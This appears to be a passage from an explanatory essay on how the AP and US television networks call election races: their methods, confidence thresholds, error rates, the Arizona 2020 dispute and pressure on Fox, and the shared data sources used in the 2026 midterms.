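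Several of the reforms lasted. Linda Mason, the CBS executive in charge of the desk in 2004, co-wrote the network's report on 2000. The AP still follows a strict form of the poll-closing rule, making no call before the last polls in the jurisdiction are due to close. Reliance on exit polls changed more, mainly because more people began voting before election day. Their share rose from about 43 percent of voters in 2018 to 70 percent in 2020, according to WBUR's *How the AP calls election winners*, which reproduces the AP's own answers to common questions.

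The AP left the exit poll consortium after 2016. Sally Buzbee, the AP's former executive editor, said in Nieman Reports' *How the AP Calls Elections* that people who vote in person on election day had become unrepresentative and that pollsters had to adjust the data more and more. In 2018 the AP introduced its own survey, VoteCast, which also reached early voters. By the 2025 general election it had replaced VoteCast with the AP Voter Poll, which combines VoteCast's methods with improved exit polling, according to the Associated Press' *How the AP calls election winners and why it matters*.

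### How the AP reaches a call

The AP's work starts months before the vote. It assigns race callers to particular states, often the same ones for many years, and they study each state's recount laws, past results and the order in which it usually counts ballots.

On election night, the AP collects vote counts from its own reporters and official websites. It converts them to a standard format and runs quality control on them, according to *It's election season again*, the AP's 2026 account of the process, published by Action News Jax. The checks matter because wrong figures from election officials have historically been the main cause of the AP's false calls.

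The AP then works out how many ballots remain by estimating turnout and subtracting the votes counted so far. Small errors in turnout become large errors in the remainder. Suppose the AP expects a million voters and officials have counted 960,000 ballots, which leaves 40,000. If turnout is really 2 percent higher, 60,000 ballots remain, half as many again. In the tightest races the AP therefore asks election officials directly how many ballots they still have, as David Scott, who oversees its elections operation, explained to Meir, in *How does AP call races?*

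The types of ballots left to count matter as well as the number. If a Republican leads by 20,000 votes with 100,000 ballots left, the Democrat needs more than 60 percent of them to win. A Democrat who keeps winning 65 percent of mail ballots and 40 percent of election day ballots would win if the remaining ballots were all mail ballots, but lose if they were all cast on election day.

| Outstanding ballots (invented example) | Her share of them | Result |
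|---|---|---|
| 70,000 mail, 30,000 election day | 57.5% | She loses by 5,000 |
| 80,000 mail, 20,000 election day | 60% | A tie |

Moving a tenth of the outstanding ballots from one type to the other erases the lead. A caller who knows only the total cannot tell these cases apart.

Past elections provide a check on the result. If a Democrat is running a few points ahead of the party's last narrow winner in every county that has reported, she is probably heading for a more comfortable win. According to Yoon (2024), in *The AP has called winners in elections for more than 170 years*, if the count shows a large lead for a candidate whom the other evidence did not favor, the AP reviews the votes before doing anything else. VNS's screens did not include this kind of review.

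All of this helps determine whether any trailing candidate can still catch the leader. The race caller proposes an answer, and the AP's decision editors must approve every call for president, senator and governor, as well as significant House races. Buzbee said that in a lopsided race an editor looks at the data and signs off, while in a close one the editor may say that a county has been reporting slowly and tell the caller to wait for another 20 percent of the vote. When she was executive editor, the tensest calls also needed her approval. Scott said that in the closest races at the top of the ticket, every member of the decision team has to agree.

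The AP calls some races as soon as the polls close, before there is any count to analyse. It does this only where one party has a long record of winning easily and the AP's voter survey confirms the expected result. If it wants a little more evidence, it can wait for the first returns and check that no county is far from its usual pattern. Buzbee said that news organisations call such races on "a very thin slice" of the vote.

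The AP is more careful where a recount is possible. Under its own guidelines, it may decline to call a race with a margin under half a percentage point, and on election night it may hold back in state legislative races with a margin under two points or 100 votes. State recount laws vary widely. Baker (2026) reported in *More than a dozen key races remain too early to call* that a losing candidate in North Carolina can request a recount if the margin is 1 percent or less, while Mississippi holds one only if a court orders it.

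Even when the margin is under half a point, the AP will call a race if it judges the lead too large in raw votes for a recount to overturn. Since 2000, only three of more than 30 statewide recounts have changed the result, and all three races were decided by hundreds of votes. In 2020 the AP declared that Biden had won Wisconsin with a lead of less than one point but more than 20,000 votes. The recount in the state's two largest counties gave him a net gain of 87 votes.

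The Associated Press does not base its calls on other news organizations' calls, victory speeches or lobbying by campaigns. A concession alone never justifies a call, but in a close race it can remove the last doubt by confirming that nobody will ask for a recount.

### Pennsylvania's Senate race in 2024

The AP's call of the Pennsylvania Senate race shows how these steps work together. The AP declared the Republican David McCormick the winner over Senator Bob Casey at 4:09 p.m. two days after the election, and explained its reasoning in *Why AP called the Pennsylvania Senate race for Dave McCormick* (2024).

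McCormick led by more than 30,000 votes, and the AP estimated that 91,000 ballots were outstanding. Casey needed about 66 percent of them, by the formula that the desks should have used with better numbers in 2000. The AP compared that requirement with where the ballots would come from. McCormick had cut Casey's leads in Philadelphia and its suburbs and built up his own in Republican areas, so too few ballots were left in places that favored Casey. Casey would have lost even with six in ten of the outstanding votes, according to WHYY's copy of the AP's explanation, *Why AP called the Pennsylvania Senate race for David McCormick*.

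The recount guideline also applied. About seven million Pennsylvanians had voted, so a lead of 30,000 was less than half a percentage point, within both the AP's margin of caution and the state's threshold for an automatic recount. The AP called the race anyway because a recount was very unlikely to change the margin by that much.

The AP's call was right, but the late ballots did favor Casey. They halved the lead McCormick had when the AP made its call, leaving him ahead by about 15,000 votes. If the AP's estimate of the number of late ballots was right, Casey won a little under six in ten of them. He refused to concede for two weeks, until the recount was under way.

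### Does the AP declare or project?

The AP says it does not make projections. Scott says this is because the AP aims to be right every time and reports who has won. NPR, which relies on the AP's calls, warned its audience in *Race calls 101* (2024) that results may therefore take longer than on networks that project winners.

Taken literally, the distinction does not hold. When the AP called Pennsylvania, nobody had counted the 91,000 ballots, so the call depended on a belief about how those people had voted. A call requires no such belief only when the lead is larger than the whole outstanding vote. Calls at poll closing depend even more on inference because, much like VNS's early projections, they are based on a survey and past elections. Buzbee described race calling as "just a probability thing", and the AP has a procedure for withdrawing a call that proves wrong.

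A better defence is that the two words stand for different levels of proof. A projection could mean that a candidate will probably win, and a declaration that no one else has a realistic path to victory. But the networks' usual threshold for calling a race is 99.5 percent, so both standards are very high, though only the networks' is stated as a number.

The AP's standard did not prevent an error in 2000, when the AP wrongly called Florida for Gore and the call stood for two hours. The AP's page on how it declares winners still cites that election as evidence of its restraint, correctly noting that it did not call the presidential race, but omits the Florida call.

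The morning after Mississippi's 2026 Senate election, the Democrat Scott Colom led Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith by 43 votes with an estimated 96 percent counted. *Mississippi Senate Race remains too close to call* (Ducre, 2026), a local television station's report, used the phrase in its everyday sense. By the AP's definitions the race was too early to call, because ordinary ballots remained to be counted, and the AP applies that label however narrow the margin.

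Three days after the election, the lead in Mississippi's US Senate race was nearly 2,500 votes, and the AP explained that it could not call the race because an unknown number of ballots were outstanding (Associated Press' *Why it’s still too early to call the US Senate race* (2026)). Mississippi has no central reporting system and few of its counties post results online, so AP staff were contacting all 82 counties directly.

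By 10 November Colom was about 2,600 votes ahead. State officials had processed about 14,200 provisional ballots and accepted around 80 percent of them, and about 2,700 absentee ballots had not come back. If none of the accepted provisional ballots had been counted yet and every absentee ballot arrived in time, about 14,000 votes remained, and Hyde-Smith would have needed 59 percent of them to catch up. A Republican could plausibly win that share in a state that last elected a Democratic senator in 1982, so the AP had good reason to wait.

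CNN projected a Colom victory the next day, before the AP had called the race (Edwards, 2026, *CNN Projects Scott Colom to Defeat Cindy Hyde-Smith*). The AP declared him the winner hours later. Counties had until 13 November to submit their certified results, so both calls came before the official count.

The AP drew criticism for waiting too long to call Alaska's Senate race. It called the race for the Democrat Mary Peltola two weeks after the election, when she had 50.1 percent of the vote and led by about 12,500 with 1,800 ballots left. Passing 50 percent mattered because Alaska uses ranked-choice voting, in which officials redistribute votes if nobody has a majority. *AP Makes the Call in Alaska* (2026), a commentary, argued that a race should be called when a reversal is no longer plausible, even if it is still mathematically possible, and that this race had met that standard at least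 three days earlier. Preliminary ranked-choice totals also pointed to a final share of about 52 percent for Peltola.

The criticism has some force, although Peltola had led by only about 2,500 votes a week earlier, with an estimated 76 percent counted. But it doesn't show that declaring is slower than projecting, because NBC and CNN, which project, called the race only after the AP did.

The AP's refusal to project does make a difference in two places. It gives the AP no intermediate category. CBS's panel had suggested in 2001 that networks describe a state as "leaning" towards a candidate, but the AP does not name likely or apparent winners, so it either makes a call or openly declines to. The refusal also governs control of Congress. The AP says that a party has won the House only after declaring 218 individual winners for it, and it does not use a national model to get there sooner. (It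 does count a seat as settled if every remaining candidate belongs to the same party.)

For an ordinary race, the public learns more from the published explanation than from the choice of verb. CBS's panel urged networks to tell viewers how and why they made calls. The AP did little of this in 2020, but it expanded its explanations in the 2022 midterms and made them central to its 2024 coverage. Julie Pace, its executive editor, said in 2022 that she hoped the effort "bolsters the public's trust in our decision desk" (Associated Press). The AP also explains why it has not made a call, as it did in Mississippi.

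These explanations let anyone with the Pennsylvania figures work out what Casey needed and judge whether he could get it. But the AP gave its estimate of 91,000 ballots as a single number, without a range. If the true figure had been twice as high, the size of error that Boccardi attributed to VNS in Florida, Casey would have needed only 58 percent. Six in ten, the share the AP used to show that he could not win, would then have been enough.

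## What a 99.5 percent confidence threshold guarantees

NBC and ABC have both publicly stated a threshold of 99.5 percent. NBC News (2020) promised to project no race until its desk was "at a minimum 99.5 percent confident of the winner", and NBC Chicago's *How the NBC News Decision Desk Calls Races on Midterm Election Night* (2022) repeated the figure for the next midterms. Rick Klein, ABC's political director, told a local station that "99.5% is the mathematical certainty that's the standard they use" (ABC11's *How ABC News makes its Election Day projections* (2020)). That threshold allows one error in 200, the same risk that VNS accepted in 2000, so "certainty" overstates it.

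"99.5 percent confident" can describe a statistical test or a probability. In a test, it means a lead this large would turn up by chance less than once in 200 times if the race were really tied. As a probability, it means the candidate has a 99.5 percent chance of winning, given everything the desk knows. VNS used its critical values for statistical tests. NBC's phrase "confident of the winner" sounds like a probability, and viewers surely hear it that way. A desk also needs the probability to decide whether a call is worth the risk.

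### What the number implies about costs

Suppose a correct early call is worth *B* more than waiting for the official result, and a false call does damage *C*. If the desk has a probability *p* of being right, a call is worth *p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C* on average. That is more than zero when:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.995 gives *C* = 199 × *B*. A desk that calls a race as soon as its confidence reaches 99.5 percent is acting as if a false call were 199 times as harmful as a correct early call is beneficial. The ratio would be 19 at a 95 percent threshold and 999 at 99.9 percent.

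Neither network presents its threshold as the result of such a calculation, and one ratio can't be right for every race. A false call in a presidential election may prompt a concession, while one in a safe state legislative seat may only embarrass the decision desk. The benefit of an early call, *B*, also varies, and is very small when the count will settle the race within minutes. Halving *B* raises the threshold from 99.5 to 99.75 percent.

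Desks seem to be stricter when the stakes are high. Cory McCartan, a statistician interviewed by Penn State, said that in very close races news organisations wait until a candidate is mathematically eliminated. An analyst on CBS's desk told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that he knew by about 1:30 a.m. that Biden had won the 2020 election, but the network took days to call it. He was right, but one correct prediction can't show whether he should have been 99.5 percent confident or only 90 percent.

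The formula also compares a call now only with no call before the official result, whereas a desk can usually look again in an hour. Suppose a false call is 100 times as bad as an early call is good, so that the formula's threshold is 99 percent, and the desk has reached 99.5. A call now is worth 0.995*B* − 0.005 × 100*B*, or about 0.5*B*. If an hour's delay would reduce the benefit by a fifth, but the votes counted in that hour would expose four out of five mistakes, waiting is worth 0.995 × 0.8*B* − 0.001 × 100*B*, or about 0.7*B*, so the desk should wait even though it has passed its threshold.

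### How many false calls to expect

A threshold limits errors only if the desk's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches actual frequency, so 99.5 percent of the calls made at 99.5 percent confidence prove right. If a well-calibrated desk makes 500 independent calls at exactly 99.5 percent, it should expect 2.5 false calls (500 × 0.005). The chance that all 500 are right is about 8 percent (0.995⁵⁰⁰).

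| False calls among 500 | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 or more | 11% |

The expected number of errors grows in proportion to the number of calls. The AP declared winners in more than 11,000 races in the 2026 primaries, according to PBS News Hour Classroom's *Monitoring the midterms* (2026). If it had made each call at exactly 99.5 percent confidence, about 55 would have been wrong. A system that made a million such calls would get about 5,000 wrong.

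Real desks should do much better than this, because 99.5 percent is their minimum and most races are well above it. Suppose that 400 of the 500 calls are landslides at 99.99 percent confidence and only 100 are at the threshold. The expected number of false calls falls to 0.54, and the chance of a night with no false calls rises to 58 percent.

Errors in race calls are correlated, because the same mistake about turnout or mail ballots can affect many states at once. This doesn't change the average number of errors, but it concentrates them in fewer elections. A desk that made no false calls in nine elections and 25 in the tenth would still average 2.5 per election. Even after several elections without a false call, a desk may therefore know little about how many it will make on its next bad night.

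Outsiders also cannot easily check whether a desk's error rate is as low as it claims. A desk with a true error rate of 1 percent, twice what it claims, would still have about a one-in-eight chance of making two or fewer false calls in 500.

### Looking at the data again and again

RTI complained that under VNS's rules, each check of the threshold was another chance to be wrong. The same complaint applies to modern desks. *How the Decision Desk Works* (Trussler 2023), a guide to the method for NBC's desk, explains that a state may send hundreds of updates in a night, each of which triggers a recalculation.

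Checking the data repeatedly can add a lot of risk. Suppose a researcher tests for a difference that doesn't exist, with a 5 percent risk of a false positive on each test. If she tests at five equally spaced points as the data come in and stops at the first positive result, her overall risk is about 14 percent. (It would be 23 percent if the five tests used separate data, but each later test includes the earlier data, so the results tend to agree.) More tests raise the risk further. A decision desk has the same problem if it checks the vote count repeatedly but applies the 99.5 percent threshold as if it were checking only once.

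Medical researchers face this problem when they check a drug trial before it ends, and they solve it by making each test stricter. With five looks, testing at the 1.6 percent level each time keeps the overall risk of error at about 5 percent. Another common design requires very strong evidence at the first look and relaxes towards the ordinary level by the last. RTI's reviewers recommended in 2001 that VNS use a sequential rule, which limits the risk of error over the whole night instead of at a single look.

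If a desk's model and starting assumptions are correct, a 99.5 percent probability of winning needs no correction for repeated checks, because it already takes into account every way the rest of the count could go. When a candidate first reaches 99.5 percent, she goes on to win 99.5 percent of the time, however often the desk checked before that.

The starting assumptions, or prior, can matter a lot. Suppose the votes so far are 200 times as likely if the Republican is going to win as if the Democrat is, a likelihood ratio of 200. If the two candidates had equal chances beforehand, the odds are now 200 to 1 for the Republican, or 99.5 percent. But if the state is so Democratic that the odds were 10 to 1 against him, they are now only 20 to 1 in his favor, or about 95 percent. A desk that called such races would be wrong about one time in 21. This is a good reason for the AP's habit of reviewing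 the votes when a candidate not favored by other evidence takes a large lead.

A desk that doesn't trust its prior can set its threshold on the likelihood ratio itself. By Ville's inequality, if the Democrat is going to win, the chance that the ratio in favor of the Republican ever reaches 200 is at most one in 200. Suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and bets on the Republican at odds that would be fair if the Democrat were going to win. He can bet so that his money always equals the likelihood ratio. If his chance of reaching $200 were more than one in 200, he could stop there and average more than a dollar, which is impossible with fair bets, no matter how many he makes.

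Ville's inequality gives a desk the kind of guarantee that RTI wanted, one that covers the whole night and requires no prior opinion about who was ahead. The guarantee still depends on a correct model of how votes arrive under either outcome. It is also an average over all the margins by which the Democrat might win, so if the Democrat wins narrowly, the chance of a wrong call can exceed one in 200.

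The hard part is getting the model right, because standard formulas for a margin of error assume a random sample, and Trussler points out that the votes counted by nine o'clock aren't one. NBC's desk instead runs its models on old elections and records how far the estimates were from the final result at each stage of the night. Trussler illustrates this with an invented state that reports in 18 updates. The standard deviation of the error in the estimated margin falls from 1.6 points at the first update to 0.3 at the seventeenth. If the errors follow a normal curve, a 99.5 percent threshold requires a lead of about 2.58 standard deviations, which is 4.2 points at the first update and 0.9 at the seventeenth.

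This method is sensible, but it assumes that errors in the next election will be similar in kind and size to past ones. If errors are really 30 percent larger than in the past, a call made exactly at the threshold has a 97.6 percent chance of being right, so one in 42 is wrong instead of one in 200. VNS's screens understated the uncertainty in Florida in 2000 in this way. Desks also have too few past elections to measure such rare errors well. A one-in-200 miss should occur only once in 200 comparable elections, and few states have held nearly that many close ones, let alone since mail voting changed how the count unfolds.

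### An Indian election called at 99.5 percent

*Modeling a sequence of multinomial data with randomly varying probabilities* (Deb, Roy and Das, 2021) tests a 99.5 percent rule on the 2020 legislative assembly election in the Indian state of Bihar, where officials count and publish each constituency's votes in rounds. Each of the 243 constituencies took between 25 and 51 rounds, with about 5,300 votes in a typical round. Most seats were contests between two alliances, so the paper tracks those two and groups everyone else into a third category.

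Their model gives each candidate a constant level of support in a constituency and lets the actual share vary randomly from round to round. It starts from the alliances' shares in the previous election and updates after each round, which yields a probability that each candidate will win and a predicted margin. Their rule for calling a seat, which they based partly on NBC's procedure, had three conditions:

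- Officials had counted at least half of the votes.
- The model gave the leader at least a 99.5 percent chance of winning.
- The predicted winning margin was at least 5 percent of the votes still to be counted.

The method called 227 seats correctly and 14 incorrectly. It never called the other two, where the winning margins were 238 and 439 votes. If its probabilities had been right, 241 calls should have produced at most 1.2 errors on average. It made nearly 12 times as many, getting about 5.8 percent of its calls wrong. If the calls were independent and the true error rate were 0.5 percent, a set of 241 calls would contain 14 or more errors less than once in a billion times.

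| Final margin (votes) | Seats | Correct | Wrong | No call | Average share counted before a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 23 | 16 | 5 | 2 | 68% |
| 2,000 to 5,000 | 29 | 25 | 4 | 0 | 74% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 34 | 30 | 4 | 0 | 61% |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 74 | 73 | 1 | 0 | 55% |
| Over 20,000 | 83 | 83 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Deb and colleagues judge that the method performs really well given how little information it uses. That is fair for forecasting from raw counts alone, but the method would have been disastrous for calling races. The winning alliance took 125 seats and needed 122 for a majority, so wrong calls in just four of its seats would have misled viewers about who controlled the state.

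The clearest evidence of why the method was wrong so often comes from Baisi, where it called the seat for the wrong candidate with nearly 55 percent of the votes counted. The race was not close, with a final margin of 16,312 votes. When Deb and colleagues shuffled the order of Baisi's rounds many times and ran the method on each version, it called the right winner 99.97 percent of the time. They conclude that the real order was quite possibly not random, though they had no information about which areas each round came from. If the first half of a count comes mostly from one candidate's strongholds, a model that projects the second half from the first will call the wrong winner with high confidence, and a stricter threshold may not help.

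The same experiment on Hilsa, which the winner took by only 13 votes, rightly produced no call in about 73 percent of the shuffled counts. When the method did make a call, it was wrong slightly more often than right. This is not in itself a failure of calibration, which concerns the accuracy of all the calls a desk makes at a given confidence. Calls in races that turn out to be nearly tied will always be less accurate than the average, since any call in a virtual tie is close to a coin toss.

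The order of the count may not be the only problem. The researchers also tested the method on simulated elections, without requiring that half the votes be counted before a call. With five candidates and 50 rounds of about 5,000 votes, it picked the wrong winner in 0.25 percent of elections when support was identical in every round. The error rate rose to 3.25 percent when support varied from round to round, and to 14.2 percent when the variations were correlated between candidates. The simulated rounds were independent of each other, so these errors did not come from a hidden order in the count. In related simulations with 25 rounds, the wrong calls came after only about 14 percent of the votes, or three or four rounds, which is very little evidence about how much the rounds differ.

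Requiring more votes to be counted before a call did help in Bihar. The method was right in 216 seats with a 30 percent minimum and in 227 with a 50 percent minimum.

American desks have information that the Bihar model lacked, so its 5.8 percent figure is weak evidence about NBC's error rate. Trussler's invented state shows how much this information helps. The Democrat wins the state with 58 percent, but the first update shows her at 28 percent. A projection that simply extends the statewide count takes 12 or 13 of the 18 updates to get close, while one that compares each county with its own past vote is roughly right from the start.

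That comparison still assumes the votes counted so far in a county resemble the rest. NBC's desk has tried treating a county's mail ballots and election day ballots as if they came from separate counties, but Trussler says the data were full of errors and the models worked in "maybe 3 states". He writes that the desk sometimes just has to wait.

G. Elliott Morris, a data journalist, took a more cautious approach in his live model of the November 2026 midterms (Morris 2026, in *Election Night 2026*). The model never projects a race from running totals, because uncounted votes often lean differently from those counted first. Instead, it updates his pre-election forecast with results from elsewhere and compares counties that have finished or almost finished counting with their last presidential vote. This would have protected it from an order like Baisi's, but it also means the model learns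 less from the early count.

### The AP's record

The AP does not publish a probability threshold for its calls, but it does report their accuracy. In 2024 it called every race for president, governor, Senate and House correctly and was 99.9 percent accurate overall, according to AP's *Our role in U.S. Elections*. For 2020, AP (2024) also reports no wrong calls in the top races and an overall accuracy of more than 99.9 percent. With about 5,000 contested races in a general election, 99.9 percent accuracy means roughly five wrong calls. If each call had exactly a 99.5 percent chance of being right, about 25 would be wrong.

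The top races allow a rough test. Each of those elections had a little over 530, counting the presidential contest separately in each state and the District of Columbia. If every AP call had exactly a 99.5 percent chance of being right, the chance of no errors would have been about 7 percent in either year and about one in 200 in both. The AP's perfect record therefore indicates that its calls in these races are, on average, safer than the networks' minimum. If each call carried the same independent risk, a perfect record over about 1,060 calls would make a true error rate above 0.3 percent unlikely.

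Landslides raise the AP's overall accuracy rate, as they did for VNS before 2000. Suppose that 4,900 of the AP's 5,000 races are so lopsided that it never gets them wrong, and that it is right in only 95 percent of the 100 close ones. It would make five false calls and still be 99.9 percent accurate. The AP's figures don't separate close races from safe ones, and the AP assesses its own accuracy, so nobody can tell from the published record how reliable its hardest calls are below the top of the ticket.

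Accuracy also depends on how long a desk is willing to wait. The AP's own voter survey interviewed more than 139,000 registered voters before the 2024 election. *Assessing AP VoteCast 2024* (AP-NORC, 2025) reports that by 5 p.m. on election day, the survey pointed to the right winner in 47 of the 50 states in the presidential race and in 96 percent of the races for president, Senate and governor. The AP's final calls in the same races were all correct. It got the remaining races right by counting votes and by leaving some, like Pennsylvania's Senate contest, uncalled for days. An accuracy figure of 99.9 percent therefore means little without a figure for how long the calls took, which the AP does not publish alongside it.

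## Arizona in 2020, the 2026 midterms and the independence of decision desks

In 2020 the main American news organisations disagreed for nine days about whether to call Arizona. Fox News called the state for Joe Biden at 11:20 p.m. Eastern time on election night, and the AP followed at 2:51 a.m. ABC, CBS, NBC and CNN did not call it until 12 November. Biden won by 10,457 votes out of nearly 3.4 million, or 0.3 percentage points.

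Each of these organisations had its own analysts, but that is only one kind of independence. A desk has independent data if its vote counts and voter surveys come from a different source than its rivals'. It has independent analysis if its own people interpret the data with their own models, whoever collected the data. It is independent of pressure if owners, viewers, politicians and competitors cannot change what it announces. A desk can have one kind of independence without the others. In 2000, the networks had several teams of analysts but took nearly all their data from VNS.

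### The late ballots in Arizona

In 2020, the disagreement over Arizona matched the data each organisation used. Fox and the AP, which both called the state for Biden on election night, used the AP's vote count and its voter survey, VoteCast. Fox had used the AP's count since 2017. The other four networks waited. They bought their counts and exit polls from Edison Research, which supplied the National Election Pool. The Wall Street Journal and NPR also gave Arizona to Biden early, according to Poynter (2024), but that was weak confirmation, since NPR simply repeats the AP's calls.

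The decision desks differed about the uncounted mail ballots. Arizona first counts the mail ballots that arrive early, and it takes days to verify those that voters hand in at the last minute. In 2020 Democrats tended to return their ballots early, while many Republicans held on to theirs. Joe Lenski, who ran Edison's election research, told Poynter that the company's models showed the late mail ballots strongly favoring Donald Trump.

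Arnon Mishkin, the head of Fox's decision desk, went on air on election night to answer the Trump campaign, which expected to win the 61 percent of about 870,000 outstanding votes that it thought it needed. Mishkin said Trump was likely to win only about 44 percent. The AP said it called Arizona for Biden because he led by about 130,000 votes with 2.6 million counted, and too few ballots remained for Trump to catch up.

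Trump's actual share of the outstanding vote can be calculated from the final result. The table excludes minor candidates and uses the final total minus the 2.6 million votes already counted as the AP's outstanding vote.

| | When Fox defended its call | When the AP explained its call |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's lead | about 190,000 | about 130,000 |
| Outstanding vote | about 870,000 | about 780,000 |
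| Share Trump needed | 61% | 58.3% |
| Share Trump won | 60.4% | 57.7% |

Trump fell short by less than one percentage point of the outstanding vote. Lenski was right about the late ballots, although Fox had named the correct winner. According to Poynter, each side still maintains that it handled Arizona correctly. Fox and the AP point out that Biden won, while Edison argues that the evidence on election night did not yet show that he would.

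Fox's call was right but probably premature. A desk leaves a cushion because its estimates may be wrong. Fox's cushion was 17 points (61 minus 44), which was enough, but the error used up more than 16 of them. If Fox was exactly 99.5 percent confident and its errors follow a normal curve, a miss that large in Trump's favor should happen about once in 150 times. Either Fox had very bad luck or, more plausibly, it had underestimated how wrong its estimate of the late vote could be. Nobody can run the same test on the AP's call, because the AP did not publish the share it expected Trump to win. The AP had three and a half more hours of counting to go on, but Biden's lead was smaller by then.

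The four networks had good reason to wait as long as they did. Biden's lead kept shrinking for more than a week, and a desk that called the state on 5 November would have relied on much the same guess about the remaining ballots as Fox did.

The dispute mattered less than it might have because Biden won Pennsylvania. Fox and the AP counted Arizona's 11 electoral votes for him and had him at 264, six short of the 270 needed to win, while the others had him at 253. Pennsylvania's 20 votes put him past 270 on either count on 7 November. If Pennsylvania had gone to Trump, the two groups could have told their audiences different things about who had won the presidency.

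Lenski concluded that desks needed to be stricter in a close election. He told Poynter that if they had wanted 99.5 percent certainty in 2020, they would need to be "even closer to 100%" in 2024. He had joined CBS's election desk as a junior associate in 1988, when it wrongly called a couple of states for Michael Dukakis, but nobody minded much because Dukakis lost in a landslide.

### Pressure on Fox News

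Fox's call enraged President Trump and many of the network's own viewers. Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and adviser, phoned Rupert Murdoch, the chairman of Fox's parent company. Murdoch later testified that he had told Kushner the numbers were the numbers. Fox never retracted the call.

Much of what outsiders know about the following weeks comes from court filings. The voting machine maker Dominion Voting Systems sued Fox for defamation over false claims that its machines had rigged the election, and its lawyers obtained thousands of internal messages before Fox settled in 2023 for about $787 million. The messages show executives and hosts worrying that angry viewers were leaving for Newsmax, a smaller conservative channel. In late November Murdoch suggested that immediately dismissing Bill Sammon, the Washington managing editor who oversaw the decision desk, would send a message to Trump's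 supporters.

Sammon retired in January 2021. That month Fox also dismissed its political editor, Chris Stirewalt, who had defended the Arizona call in public. Fox attributed his departure to a restructuring, but Stirewalt attributed it to the call. Mishkin kept his job, and Poynter described him in 2024 as still leading the desk.

The New York Times later reported that the pressure had also affected Fox's decision on Nevada. On 6 November the desk was ready to call the state for Biden, which would have made Fox the first network to declare him the next president. According to the Times, Jay Wallace, the president of Fox News, refused. He may have had a good reason, because Nevada's six electoral votes would have taken Biden to 270 only if the Arizona call held, and his lead there was still shrinking. But the Times also reported that Suzanne Scott, Fox's chief executive, told colleagues in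 mid-November that ratings would have been higher if Fox had not called Arizona. If executives concerned about ratings can veto a call, viewers cannot tell whether a network is holding back because the evidence is insufficient.

At Fox in 2020, the pressure reached the decision desk through senior management, whereas in 2000 it had come from competition between networks. The networks' reforms after Florida dealt mainly with the temptation to keep up with competitors, and CBS's panel wanted a senior manager in charge who could resist it.

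### One count and one survey

The split between the AP's customers and Edison's ended in 2025. Axios' *Most major TV networks will use AP data* (2025) reported that on 15 October the AP announced a deal to supply the vote count for 2026 and 2028 to ABC, CBS, NBC and CNN as well as Fox. The polling firm SSRS bought Edison the same day. The AP had set up a separate business unit that January to earn more from its election data, according to TheWrap.

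Two weeks later SSRS (2025) announced the Voter Poll, a single survey that merged VoteCast with Edison's exit poll. ABC, CBS, NBC, CNN, Fox and the AP signed up, and Lenski stayed on to help lead it. For the 2026 midterms SSRS (2026) added MS NOW, formerly MSNBC, and extended the survey to all 50 states.

| | 2000 | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the five main networks' vote counts | VNS | AP for Fox, Edison for the other four | AP |
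| Source of their voter surveys | VNS | VoteCast for Fox, Edison for the other four | The Voter Poll |
| Separate decision desks at those networks | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The five networks are therefore back to one source of data, with one more desk than in 2000. CBS's panel concluded after Florida that checking the AP's separate count would have warned the desks about VNS's figures. In 2026 the desks were already using the AP's count, so it could no longer serve as a separate check.

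Decision Desk HQ, an election data firm, runs a second national count and makes its own calls for clients that include NewsNation, Newsmax, The Hill and X, according to Singh (2026) in *Explainer-How US news organizations will make midterm race calls*. Software and staff collect about 80 percent of its votes directly from official election sites, and reporters collect the rest. Its team must agree unanimously on a projection, and its head of data science must approve it. The AP planned to use more than 4,000 reporters at county offices and polling places in 2026. Both organisations depend on the same local officials, so comparing their counts can reveal errors in collection or data entry but not a mistake in a county's own total.

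The shared survey is more elaborate than the exit poll that misled VNS. According to the methods statement for the 2025 elections (SSRS, 2025), the target in New Jersey was 4,000 interviews, 1,500 with people leaving the polls at 30 precincts and 2,500 with registered voters reached online or by phone before election day. If voters in the second group had not confirmed in their first interview that they had voted, SSRS tried to reach them again between 5 p.m. on the eve of the election and several hours before the polls closed, to ask whether they had voted and for whom. To counter the refusals that had long troubled exit polls, it sampled more people from groups that often don't answer, such as young voters and those whom its models identified as strong Trump supporters.

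SSRS put the sampling error for New Jersey at plus or minus 2.1 points for a candidate's share, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The error in a lead is about twice that, because a vote that one candidate loses usually goes to the other. A desk that had only this survey would want a lead of about 5.5 points to call the race with 99.5 percent confidence. That figure allows only for sampling error, and SSRS warns that question wording and other faults could add to the error. SSRS also warns that statisticians have not agreed how to calculate margins of error for samples like this one, which include people from a commercial online panel.

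SSRS also adjusts the survey to match the actual result once the votes are in, so the final survey can't serve as a check on the count. A desk that wants to use the survey to question a strange vote count has to look at the earlier, unadjusted numbers.

### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, and the desks that shared the AP's count announced the result at different times. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising Poynter's coverage, gives the times of three House calls. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win Control of House and Senate in Midterm Rout of Republicans* (2026) adds the time of ABC's call.

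| Organisation | House call (Eastern time) | Source of vote count |
|---|---|---|
| NewsNation | 9:11 p.m. | Decision Desk HQ |
| MS NOW | 9:59 p.m. | AP |
| CNN | 10:04 p.m. | AP |
| ABC | 10:19 p.m. | AP |
| AP | early Wednesday | AP |

The three networks using the AP's vote count called the House within 20 minutes of one another, at least 48 minutes after NewsNation. This resembles Arizona, where timing also followed the data source, though four calls are too few to separate the effect of the data from that of the analysts. MS NOW had planned to take its race calls from the AP, but its House call cannot have come from the AP, which waited until it had declared 218 individual Democratic winners, according to News From The States' *Democrats win sizable US House majority amid sweep of close races* (2026).

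On the 2006 midterm night, the desks had made their calls closer together. According to Pew Research Center, ABC projected the House result one minute after the first network did. CNN made its projection at 11:08 p.m., CBS at 11:09 and Fox at 11:18.

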